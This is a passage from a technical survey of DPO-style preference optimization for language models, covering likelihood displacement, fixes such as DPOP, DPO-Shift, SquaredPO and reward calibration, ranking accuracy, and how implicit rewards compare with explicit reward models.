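The first term raises it. The second lowers it if the two gradients point in similar directions, as they typically do. Let κ be the cosine of the angle between them. If κ is positive, the chosen response does not fall and the rejected response does not rise as long as

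κ ‖g_r‖/‖g_c‖ ≤ w_c/w_r ≤ ‖g_r‖/(κ ‖g_c‖)

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Below it both responses become less likely, and above it both become more likely.

Suppose κ is 0.8 and the rejected response's gradient is 1.5 times as long as the chosen one's. The band then runs from 1.2 to 1.875. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band, so both probabilities fall. A ratio of 1.5 would raise the chosen response's probability and still lower the rejected one's, but a ratio of 2 would raise both.

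### Adding a likelihood term

Pang and colleagues add the chosen response's negative log-probability to the loss, divided by its length in tokens:

L = L_DPO − α log π_θ(y_c|x) / |y_c|

The likelihood term adds α/|y_c| to the weight w_c, which is 0.005 for α = 1 and a 200-token response. With β = 0.1, DPO's own weight is 0.05 at the start of training, so the ratio w_c/w_r is initially 1.1. Once the chosen response leads by 3 in implicit reward, DPO's weight has fallen to about 0.0047, and the ratio is slightly above 2. The likelihood term therefore matters most for pairs that the model already ranks correctly, on which DPO alone would have little effect.

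The experiment used Llama-2-70B-Chat and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and Pang and colleagues paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The table shows test accuracy after one round of training.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
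| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the rejected solutions more likely along with the chosen ones. Combining its loss with the DPO loss made the chosen solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and performed better than either loss alone. Running supervised fine-tuning first and then DPO did not have the same effect, so the likelihood term has to be present during preference training. After four rounds of training, each with new solutions from the latest model, accuracy reached 81.6 percent.

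Pang and colleagues support the term by experiment and chose α = 1 after trying four values. With the term added, the policy that minimizes the combined loss is in general no longer the RLHF optimum. Razin and colleagues later extended their theory to show how such a term counteracts displacement. Their refusal experiment independently tested the term on a different task, where it prevented the damage.

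However, the term can overshoot. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model using contrastive preference optimization, whose loss also includes a likelihood term. (This is a different method from constrained preference optimization, which is also abbreviated CPO.) The ratio often reached or exceeded the upper edge of the band, and both responses tended to become more likely.

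### DPOP and DPO-Shift

A likelihood term acts on every pair, even if the chosen response is already becoming more likely. DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, acts only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. It subtracts

βλ max( 0, log( π_ref(y_c|x) / π_θ(y_c|x) ) )

from the difference in implicit rewards inside the DPO loss. While the penalty is active, the ratio w_c/w_r is 1 + λ. In the earlier example, the DPO loss fell although the chosen response's log-probability dropped by 10, because the rejected one's dropped by 30. With λ = 5, the same change raises the DPOP loss from 0.693 to 3.05.

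DPOP responds directly to the observed failure rather than following from a new derivation of the objective, and it adds a coefficient that developers have to tune. The supervised term in the refusal experiment has a similar purpose but acts on every pair, so its success there does not test DPOP.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead weaken the push against the rejected response by multiplying its implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1:

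−log σ( β log( π_θ(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − f β log( π_θ(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) )

Multiplying only one of the two rewards by f makes the ratio w_c/w_r equal to 1/f. To keep this ratio within the example's band of 1.2 to 1.875, f would have to lie between 0.53 and 0.83. The multiplication also breaks a step in the DPO derivation, because the β log Z(x) terms no longer cancel. The loss omits the remainder, (1 − f) β log Z(x).

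Yang and colleagues do prove what one small training step does. Compared with DPO, the step changes the chosen response's log-probability by an amount proportional to

(1 − f) ⟨g_c, g_r⟩

and a smooth version of reward accuracy by an amount proportional to

(1 − f) ( ⟨g_c, g_r⟩ − ‖g_r‖² )

The first quantity was positive for 71.4 percent of test pairs from UltraFeedback, and the second was negative for 81.7 percent. A smaller f therefore usually makes chosen responses more likely but separates them less well from rejected ones, as the experiments also found.

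The benefit to response quality is less clear. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B with 16 settings each, some of which changed f during training. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 10, the best setting beat DPO by 6.738 to 6.513 for Llama and by 7.044 to 6.875 for Qwen. But only 7 of the 16 settings beat DPO for Llama and 3 for Qwen, and picking the best of 16 favors the new method even if the differences are random.

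With f fixed at 0.95, perplexity on the chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so a lower value means the model gives the text a higher probability. But the MT-Bench score at this setting was slightly below DPO's for Llama and equal to it for Qwen. Shi and colleagues likewise found that a higher probability of the chosen responses does not necessarily mean better answers.

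DPO-Shift won more clearly in direct comparisons with DPO, but the judge was given the dataset's reference answer and told to consider how close each response was to it. That rewards what DPO-Shift is designed to do. These tests come from the method's developers, who compared it only with DPO.

### Changing the divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, return to the RLHF objective and replace its KL penalty. Write t for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The new penalty is

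Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(t)

where f is now a function. The choice f(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL. The DPO derivation still works for other functions, with β f′(t) as the implicit reward, if f′(t) goes to minus infinity as t goes to zero. This condition ensures that the optimal policy gives every response some probability.

Pipano and colleagues' second condition is that f has its minimum at 1 or above. They prove that this is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient. The condition comes from an objective that gives the same loss but penalizes changes only for responses in the dataset. Suppose that, for a given prompt, some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it. If f has its minimum at a point c no greater than 1, the optimal policy for that objective gives each response in the dataset at most c times its reference probability.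 For the reverse KL, c is 1/e, so even the chosen response falls to 37 percent of its reference probability or lower.

Their loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which gives the implicit reward β (log t)/t. They compared it with DPO and χPO, another loss from the same family, by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each loss to summarize Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's summaries to those of the original model.

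| Passes over the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO also reduced displacement but did not eliminate it. With DPO, 99.6 percent of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass continued to lose probability in each of the next three, compared with 4.2 percent with SquaredPO.

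However, SquaredPO's results are close to 50 percent, the score an unchanged model would get in every row. All runs used β = 0.01, but this value limits SquaredPO much more tightly than DPO. To predict a preference of 2/3, DPO needs a difference of 69 between the two log-ratios. SquaredPO makes the same prediction if the chosen response keeps its reference probability and the rejected one falls to about 1/22 of its reference probability, a log-ratio of only −3.1.

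This may explain the smaller displacement better than the mechanism Pipano and colleagues suggest. They point out that the effective coefficient β/t grows as the chosen response becomes less likely, which should push its probability back up. But the coefficient also grows as the rejected response becomes less likely. If the chosen response has fallen to half its reference probability and the rejected one to a tenth, the loss pushes the rejected response down about ten times as hard as it pushes the chosen one up. A comparison in which both methods move equally far from the reference model would help settle the question.

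After one pass, SquaredPO was slightly behind DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-controlled win rate of 29.2 percent against 29.6, and the two were level on MT-Bench. Pipano and colleagues had not tuned SquaredPO's hyperparameters. The developers again ran these tests themselves, and the win rates come from a single model and training dataset.

### Reward calibration

Chen and colleagues use their analysis to correct the balance during training. Their method, reward calibration, measures the lengths of the two gradients and rescales the weights so that

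w_c/w_r = ‖g_r‖/‖g_c‖

This is the middle of the disentanglement band on a logarithmic scale. It gives a ratio of 1.5 in the earlier example. The method works with DPO, IPO and many other losses, and it does not require choosing f or λ.

For a single pair and very small steps, the correction is guaranteed to work whenever κ is between 0 and 1. Actual training departs from these conditions. To save time, the implementation measures gradients only near the model's output and averages the ratios over many steps, and the optimizer rescales the gradients further. The analysis also leaves out interference from other training pairs. In the experiments, calibration often kept the chosen response's probability from falling. It added little training time, which rose from about 11 to 11.4 hours for Mistral-7B and from 50 to 59 minutes for a small Pythia model.

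The largest reported gain is hard to interpret. For Mistral-7B trained with DPO, calibration raised the average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. Without calibration, the model scored 22.7 percent on ARC, whose questions mostly have four options, and 11.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten, both close to chance. Yet it solved 37.6 percent of GSM8K problems, about as many as the calibrated model, so a general loss of ability does not easily explain the low scores. Mistral-7B models trained with most of the other losses averaged about 36 without calibration.

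On Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary DPO training worked, calibration raised the average only from 44.8 to 45.3. The standard errors on the individual benchmarks ranged from about 0.5 to 3 points, so this difference could be noise.

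## How often DPO-trained models rank the preferred response higher

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Angelica Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that public models of the time, trained with DPO or RLHF, gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in fewer than 60 percent of pairs on most datasets. The DPO loss might lead one to expect this in nearly every pair, because the loss depends on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, and training widens that gap even when both probabilities fall.

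### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which π(y_c|x) is at least as high as π(y_r|x). Reward accuracy for a DPO model is the share in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. It therefore measures whether training has raised the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, not whether the chosen response is more probable.

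Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, and training changes these to −115 and −105. Under the trained model, the rejected response is still about 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one, so the ranking is wrong. But with β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are +0.5 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one, so the pair counts as correct when measuring reward accuracy, and its DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313.

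In RLHF, reward accuracy describes the reward model and ranking accuracy describes the policy. The two measures can be almost unrelated. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that, after DPO, the implicit rewards and the probabilities rank the two responses in the same order in only about half of pairs.

### Measurements on models of 2023 and early 2024

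Angelica Chen and colleagues took 1,000 random examples from each of six preference datasets and scored them with more than a dozen open models, from GPT-2 to models with 7 billion parameters. Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tülu-2-DPO-7B were trained with DPO, and Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT with RLHF. The table compares the two DPO models with the same models before DPO. "Total" uses the probability of the whole response, and "per token" uses the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities.

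| Dataset and measure | Zephyr before DPO | Zephyr after DPO | Tülu 2 before DPO | Tülu 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (assistant replies), per token | 49.5% | 50.9% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF, total | 46.2% | 46.5% | 46.7% | 46.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit answers), per token | 43.9% | 42.5% | 44.4% | 45.3% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, total | 23.5% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
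| AlpacaFarm (instructions), per token | 54.5% | 54.3% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, total | 41.5% | 42.1% | 41.9% | 42.1% |

DPO hardly changed these scores. The main exception to the low scores was a synthetic dataset on which Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 95.1 percent per token. But GPT-2, which had no preference training, scored 81.5 percent on the same dataset, so the pairs must be easy to tell apart.

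Models scored only 1 to 4 percent on UltraFeedback, but they had to put four responses in exactly the right order. Random guessing would succeed 4.2 percent of the time. Since every model scored below that, something other than the models, such as ties among the ratings, may have lowered the scores.

Response length badly distorts the total measure. Every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so long responses have low probabilities however good they are, but people tend to prefer them. On the Stanford Human Preferences test set, all the models scored between 23.1 and 24.8 percent. Since GPT-2 scored about the same as a much larger model with preference training, the measure probably reflects mainly which response is shorter.

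Averaging over tokens removes much of this effect, but a language model does not generate responses according to their per-token averages. Angelica Chen and colleagues point out that it is unclear how one would sample from a distribution based on these averages, so they report results with and without averaging.

### What perfect optimization would achieve

Low accuracy is surprising only if the derivation predicts something higher. Let α be the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. As noted earlier, the DPO loss is lowest when h, the difference between the two log-ratios, equals (1/β) log( α/(1 − α) ). Taking the exponential of both sides gives

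π*(y_c|x) / π*(y_r|x) = [ π_ref(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ] × ( α/(1 − α) )^(1/β)

RLHF has the same optimum if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. With α = 0.75 and β = 0.1, the last factor is 3^10 = 59,049, or about 11 nats. The optimal policy would therefore correct the ranking if the reference model favored the rejected response by 10 nats, but not by 20.

The idealized ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which this ratio is above 1. Angelica Chen and colleagues computed it on AlpacaFarm, where four people judged each pair. For unanimous votes, they assumed a dissenting share of 0.001 to keep the ratio finite. They did not know β for every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The table gives the medians.

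| Model | Per token: actual | Per token: idealized | Total: actual | Total: idealized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The gap between actual and idealized accuracy ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points. Part of this gap could be a failure to generalize, because the idealized policy has been fitted to the pairs used to measure accuracy, while the public models may never have seen them in training.

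The idealized values for total probability are also hard to reconcile with the formula. A larger β always lowers the idealized accuracy, so the median of the five values is the one for β = 1. At that β, a vote of three to one multiplies the odds by 3, and a unanimous vote multiplies them by about 1,000. This corrects a wrong ranking only if the reference model favors the dispreferred response by less than 1.1 nats in the first case or 6.9 in the second. To raise accuracy from about 42 to 99 percent, nearly all the wrongly ranked pairs would have to be that close, although a few extra tokens in one response can create a larger gap. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote only doubles the odds, yet the lowest idealized value reported for Zephyr is 90 percent.

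The per-token values are more plausible numerically, because responses differ much less in average log-probability per token than in total log-probability. But DPO's loss uses totals, so the formula does not give its optimum for per-token averages. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain. Its existence is less uncertain, because at β = 0.1 the optimum would overcome the reference model's lead for the dispreferred response by up to 11 nats after a vote of three to one and 69 nats after a unanimous vote.

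### Why DPO seldom corrects a wrong ranking

Testing a model on its training pairs avoids the problem of generalization. Angelica Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three runs each. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the initially wrong rankings by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. DPO mostly widened the margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had started to rise.

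The loss function helps to explain this. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is higher by c. The ranking changes when h reaches c, so the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if the loss on that pair is at most

−log σ(βc)

For β = 0.1, the table gives this threshold and the weighting factor in the DPO gradient when the ranking changes. The loss starts at 0.693 and the factor at 0.5.

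| Reference model's lead for the rejected response | Loss when the ranking changes | Gradient factor at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 5 nats | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 0.007 |

If the reference model favors the rejected response by 20 nats and β = 0.1, the loss must fall by more than four-fifths before the ranking changes, and the pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction". At β = 0.01, the ranking changes at a higher loss, 0.598, but a smaller β also ties the policy less closely to the reference model.

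Angelica Chen and colleagues conclude that even mild errors in the reference model can make it virtually impossible for DPO to correct a ranking. Their theorem supports a weaker claim. It gives the loss at which a ranking changes but does not show that training cannot reach that loss. If a pair's only label favors the chosen response, the gradient is nonzero at every finite margin. In their experiments, further training did correct more rankings, but by then the model was overfitting.

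Response length probably contributes too. The hardest pairs to correct were much longer than the easy ones, and differences in total log-probability tend to grow with length.

DPO can rank responses wrongly even when the reference model favors none of them, as in the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues. There, DPO puts the best response last when comparisons between the other two dominate the data. IPO and DPOP produced the same wrong order, but AuxDPO kept the correct one.

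### Losses that aim to correct the ranking

The direct way to remove the threshold is to ignore the reference model where it favors the rejected response. Let Δ be the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, and let Δ_ref be the same difference for the reference model. DPO uses Δ − Δ_ref in its loss. Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), which Yuan and colleagues propose, uses

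Δ − max(0, Δ_ref)

A wrongly ranked pair then becomes correct when its loss falls to 0.693, however large the reference model's lead was.

In 2026, Yuan and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback with DPO and with HyPO, using identical settings. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 55.9 percent with DPO and 60.4 percent with HyPO. The improvement is modest partly because HyPO at most doubles the gradient factor at the start of training, from 0.5 to 1. A better reference model does not eliminate misranking either, since even one already trained with SimPO favored the rejected response in about 45 percent of pairs.

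Yang and colleagues' constrained preference optimization adds a requirement to the RLHF objective that the policy rank every pair correctly by a margin γ. The resulting method, E-CPOC, replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, and its loss is algebraically identical to that of the smoothed version of HyPO.

This loss favors the chosen response more than the constraint requires. Suppose the reference model favors the rejected response by 20 nats, three-quarters of raters prefer the chosen one, and β is 0.1. At DPO's optimum, the rejected response still leads by 9 nats. A constraint with γ = 0 would make the two responses equally likely. Without smoothing, the loss is minimized when the chosen response leads by 11 nats, because it cancels the rejected response's lead under the reference model and adds the full effect of the raters' preference. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if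 a label is wrong and the reference model was right to disagree with it, HyPO pushes the model harder toward the error.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, train models on ranked lists of five responses instead of pairs. Their losses, called f-RPO, raise the implicit rewards of responses near the top of a list and lower those of responses further down. They measured how well a model's per-token probabilities reproduced the correct order, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation was 0.03 before training, 0.10 after DPO and 0.16 after the best f-RPO loss. The model trained with that loss ordered 56.7 percent of pairs correctly, up from 51.6 percent before training. For another model, DPO raised the correlation by only 0.01 from a starting value of 0.44.

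Haldar and colleagues also prove that their optimal policy ranks neighboring responses correctly if β is no larger than the difference in implicit reward divided by the reference model's log-probability lead for the worse response. The same condition applies to DPO's optimal policy. With α = 0.75, the difference in implicit reward is ln 3, so if the reference model favors the worse response by 20 nats, β can be at most (ln 3)/20, or about 0.055.

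### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Angelica Chen and colleagues tested whether a model that ranks more response pairs correctly also writes better answers. They had Pythia 2.8B answer 500 training prompts at different stages of DPO, and GPT-4 compared its answers with the reference model's. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still falling.

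In a second experiment, the researchers multiplied the reference model's term in the DPO loss by a number between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when this number was at least 1.25, a setting that strengthens the reference model's influence. The researchers suspect that widening the margins too far damages abilities the model learned in pretraining. Both experiments used one model and one dataset, so the two measures may stop moving together at a different distance from the reference model in other settings.

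*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a more specific reason why the win rate can fall even as the DPO loss improves, namely that probability moves to bad responses outside the data. This would explain why it can help to stop training very early, or to choose checkpoints by win rate instead of validation loss.

Results with newer losses also suggest that correcting rankings is not the only way to improve answers. *FocalPO* (2025) takes the opposite approach to HyPO, concentrating on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, although the ranking is based on the implicit reward rather than the policy's probabilities. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, FocalPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with all four starting models. HyPO did better still, but it also used a stronger reference model and a fixed extra margin. On the two Llama 3 models, HyPO's AlpacaEval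 win rates averaged 8.9 points above DPO's with those additions and 4.7 points above without them.

The f-RPO results also show no simple relation between ranking and win rate. The loss based on reverse KL gave the best ranking on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the loss based on total variation, another measure of the difference between distributions, had the higher win rate on three of the four models that Haldar and colleagues tested for generation.

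### Did the derivation promise high ranking accuracy?

One defense of DPO is that it was never meant to produce high ranking accuracy. The original paper claims that DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, which describes a change from the starting model. The derivation leads to the optimal policy π*, which may itself rank the rejected response higher. Yang and colleagues call this "not a failure of RLHF itself", because the objective deliberately balances reward against distance from the reference model.

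Ranking accuracy is also a poor measure of what a model will write. A policy could split a probability of 0.9 evenly among a million good long answers and give one bad short answer a probability of 0.1. It would write a good answer 90 percent of the time, but rank the bad answer above every good one. Angelica Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study how the algorithms work, and do not recommend it as a measure of quality.

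The reply rebuts the common belief that preference training makes a model assign higher probability to preferred responses than to rejected ones, but it does not fully explain the results on training pairs. When β is small and most raters clearly prefer the same response, the derivation predicts that the policy should correct many of the reference model's rankings, but in practice few changed before overfitting began. Training therefore ended far from the optimum, although the derivation assumes exact optimization. Stopping short of the optimum may be better, because HH-RLHF has one rater per pair, and the optimum for a single label is an infinite margin.

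## The reward implied by a DPO model compared with a trained reward model

A DPO-trained model with low ranking accuracy can still be a good reward model, because reward accuracy is a separate measure. The derivation shows that a sufficiently flexible policy can express the right reward, but it does not guarantee that training on a limited set of comparisons will find a reward that also works on new responses. Some training methods use the implicit reward to label new data, so they depend on it working on those responses.

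### Two scores from one language model

An explicit reward model and an implicit one can start from the same language model, train on the same pairs and minimize the same Bradley–Terry loss. As Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, point out, they then differ only in how they compute the score. The implicit model uses β log(π/π_ref), and the explicit one uses

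r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩

where h(x, y) is the model's hidden vector after it has processed the prompt and the whole response, and u holds the weights of the added linear layer. The explicit score depends on the response only through this vector, whereas the implicit score adds up log-ratios for the particular tokens in the response.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained DPO models and reward models on three preference datasets. They started from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, with three runs each, and tested every model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The table shows reward accuracy averaged over the three starting models.

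| Training data | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7% | 79.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6% | 72.3% | 66.8% | 63.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5% | 78.8% | 67.9% | 65.4% |

On familiar data, neither the implicit reward nor the explicit reward model had a consistent advantage. On the other datasets, the explicit model had the higher average in all nine combinations of starting model and training data, by 1 to 5 points. With Gemma-2B, however, the implicit reward was slightly ahead in 4 of 15 comparisons on individual datasets. When trained on Chatbot Arena, it also did better on RewardBench, at 60.1 percent against 56.3.

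Lin and colleagues also tested two kinds of shift separately, using Gemma-2B. In the first test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the second, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on responses that newer models had written to similar prompts. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both.

The difference can also affect the policy. In iterative DPO, a model generates several responses to each new prompt, and DPO trains it on pairs made of the highest- and lowest-reward responses. Gemma-2B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 10.1 percent after ordinary DPO. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9 percent with an explicit reward model and to 11.1 percent with the implicit reward.

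These experiments do not isolate the effect of the score formula, because Lin and colleagues trained the explicit models for one pass and the implicit ones for two, with different learning rates. Razin and colleagues used the same settings for both kinds of model, and both kinds fitted more than 99 percent of the training pairs.

### Why the implicit reward depends on exact wording

Razin and colleagues analyze how one training step on a pair changes the score of another response. They hold the hidden vectors fixed, so training changes only the linear layer u in the explicit model and only the unembeddings in the implicit one. The explicit score of another response ȳ to a prompt x̄ then changes in proportion to

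⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y_c) − h(x, y_r)⟩

Suppose the hidden vectors are (1, 0) after "yes", (−1, 0) after "no", (0.9, 0.3) after "certainly" and (−0.8, 0.4) after "nope". Training the explicit model to prefer "yes" to "no" moves u in the direction (2, 0). This raises the score of "certainly" by 1.8 units and lowers that of "nope" by 1.6, although neither word was in the comparison. The preference generalizes because words with similar meanings have similar hidden vectors.

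In the implicit model, the same step changes only the unembeddings of "yes" and "no". The logits of "certainly" and "nope" stay the same, so their probabilities change by the same factor and their implicit rewards remain equal. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses, this equality holds throughout training, so the implicit model's accuracy stays at 50 percent on pairs of tokens that never appeared as responses in training, with ties counted as half correct. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the widest-margin linear separator of the training data ranks correctly.

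With longer responses, the implicit model can do worse than chance. Each position in the new response interacts with each position in a training response. The effect is the inner product of the two hidden vectors, multiplied by one of the coefficients that also appear in the theory of likelihood displacement. Let a be the token in the new response, b the token in the training response, and q and p the model's next-token distributions at those two positions. The coefficient is

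[a = b] − p(a) − q(b) + Σ_z p(z) q(z)

where the bracket is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose the model gives "sure" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and a third token 0.1 at both positions. If "sure" appears in the chosen response, its coefficient for another "sure" is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. Its coefficient for "certainly" is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. Raising the reward of one word can therefore lower that of its synonym.

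The theorem makes the strong assumption that hidden vectors stay fixed. The same group's explanation of likelihood displacement relied on these vectors moving, and their movement can change the relative probabilities of tokens outside the comparison. The theorem's exact 50 percent should therefore not hold in ordinary training, so Razin and colleagues trained all parameters in their experiments.

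### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The first experiment used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers used "yes" or "sure" to agree, and the rejected ones used "no" or "never" to disagree. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these answers perfectly, including on new prompts. Razin and colleagues then tested them on reworded answers, which used "certainly" or "absolutely" to agree and "not really" or "nope" to disagree. The explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100 percent, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2 percent.

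The implicit rewards thus nearly always ranked the answers in the wrong order. Negative coefficients can explain this. When "sure" and "certainly" are both likely, raising the probability of "sure" lowers that of "certainly"; similarly, when "never" and "nope" are both likely, lowering the probability of "never" raises that of "nope". However, this was an extreme test because the training data contained only four different chosen answers and four rejected ones.

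The larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the responses in the test set. The table shows average reward accuracy.

| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
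| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust than explicit ones to changes in wording. The explicit models were more accurate on all the reworded sets, but they were already 10.6 points ahead on the original one. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds by between 6 and 7 points. Translation, which changes nearly every word, lowered the accuracy of the explicit models by 9 to 11 points and that of the implicit ones by only 3 to 4. The smaller drop may be partly because the implicit models were already closer to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Still, if dependence on exact words were the whole cause of the gap, one would expect translation to widen it.

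Razin and colleagues explain the gap on the original test set by noting that test responses have a similar meaning to training responses but different wording. If so, more training data should narrow the gap, because fewer words in the test responses would be new. This could be why Lin and colleagues, who used far larger training sets, found almost no gap on familiar data.

Stronger support comes from models trained on 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions from RewardMATH. Explicit and implicit reward models both scored 97 percent on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but on RewardBench's mathematics questions the explicit models scored 98.8 percent and the implicit models 51.5 percent. Razin and colleagues treat the difference between the two datasets as a change in wording within one subject.

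The explicit models did worse than the implicit models on some new subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, they were 22 points behind on RewardBench's mathematics questions and 8 points behind on code. After training on RewardMATH, they were 14 points behind on code. But they matched the implicit models on RewardMATH after training on UltraFeedback, so a change of subject does not always favor the implicit reward. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the implicit models' advantage to future work.

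Further experiments with Llama 3.1 8B tested two other possible causes of the gap. The overall pattern did not change when the explicit model averaged the hidden vectors over all tokens of the response, or when the implicit model omitted the reference model. A third kind of reward model prompts the language model to judge whether the response is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Its accuracy was 71.4 percent on UltraFeedback and 66.7 percent on the paraphrases, closer to the explicit models than to the implicit ones. As with the implicit models, its score depends on token probability, but the token is always "Yes", whatever words the response contains.

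### Does ranking solutions require the ability to write them?

A rival explanation is that the implicit reward model has a harder task. Raising a response's implicit reward means making the model more likely to produce it, while an explicit reward model only has to check the response. For many problems, it is harder to find a solution than to check one.

Razin and colleagues prove that good ranking does not require good generation. A model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With β = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct solution once in a trillion attempts, the trained model could rank all solutions correctly and still produce a correct one only about twice in 100 million attempts.

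They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but no fast general method for finding one is known. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of valid and invalid routes from 1,000 graphs with ten vertices. On new graphs, the implicit models ranked 99.3 percent of pairs correctly and the explicit ones 98.0 percent, but the implicit models produced no valid routes when asked to generate them.

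The failure to generate routes is not surprising, because a random ordering of ten vertices has about a 1 in 180,000 chance of following a given cycle, and Razin and colleagues sampled one route per graph. But the result shows that an implicit model can learn to check solutions it cannot write, so a difference in difficulty between checking and writing is not enough to cause the accuracy gap. The result does not settle whether such a difference explains why policies trained with DPO and RLHF differ in quality.

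### Rewards for individual tokens

The implicit reward of a response is a sum over its tokens, so each token can be given a reward of its own:

r̂_t = β log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. This looks like a free measure of which words made a response good, but the DPO loss depends only on the total. For a three-token response with a total reward of 0.6, token rewards of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (0.6, 0, 0) and (2, −1.4, 0) all give the same loss.

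*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) uses these token rewards to weight tokens during DPO training. A small network computes a weight c_t for each token from the size of its implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. The DPO loss uses the sum of c_t r̂_t in place of the unweighted sum of r̂_t. The weights average 1 within each response, and training starts with a short period of ordinary DPO.

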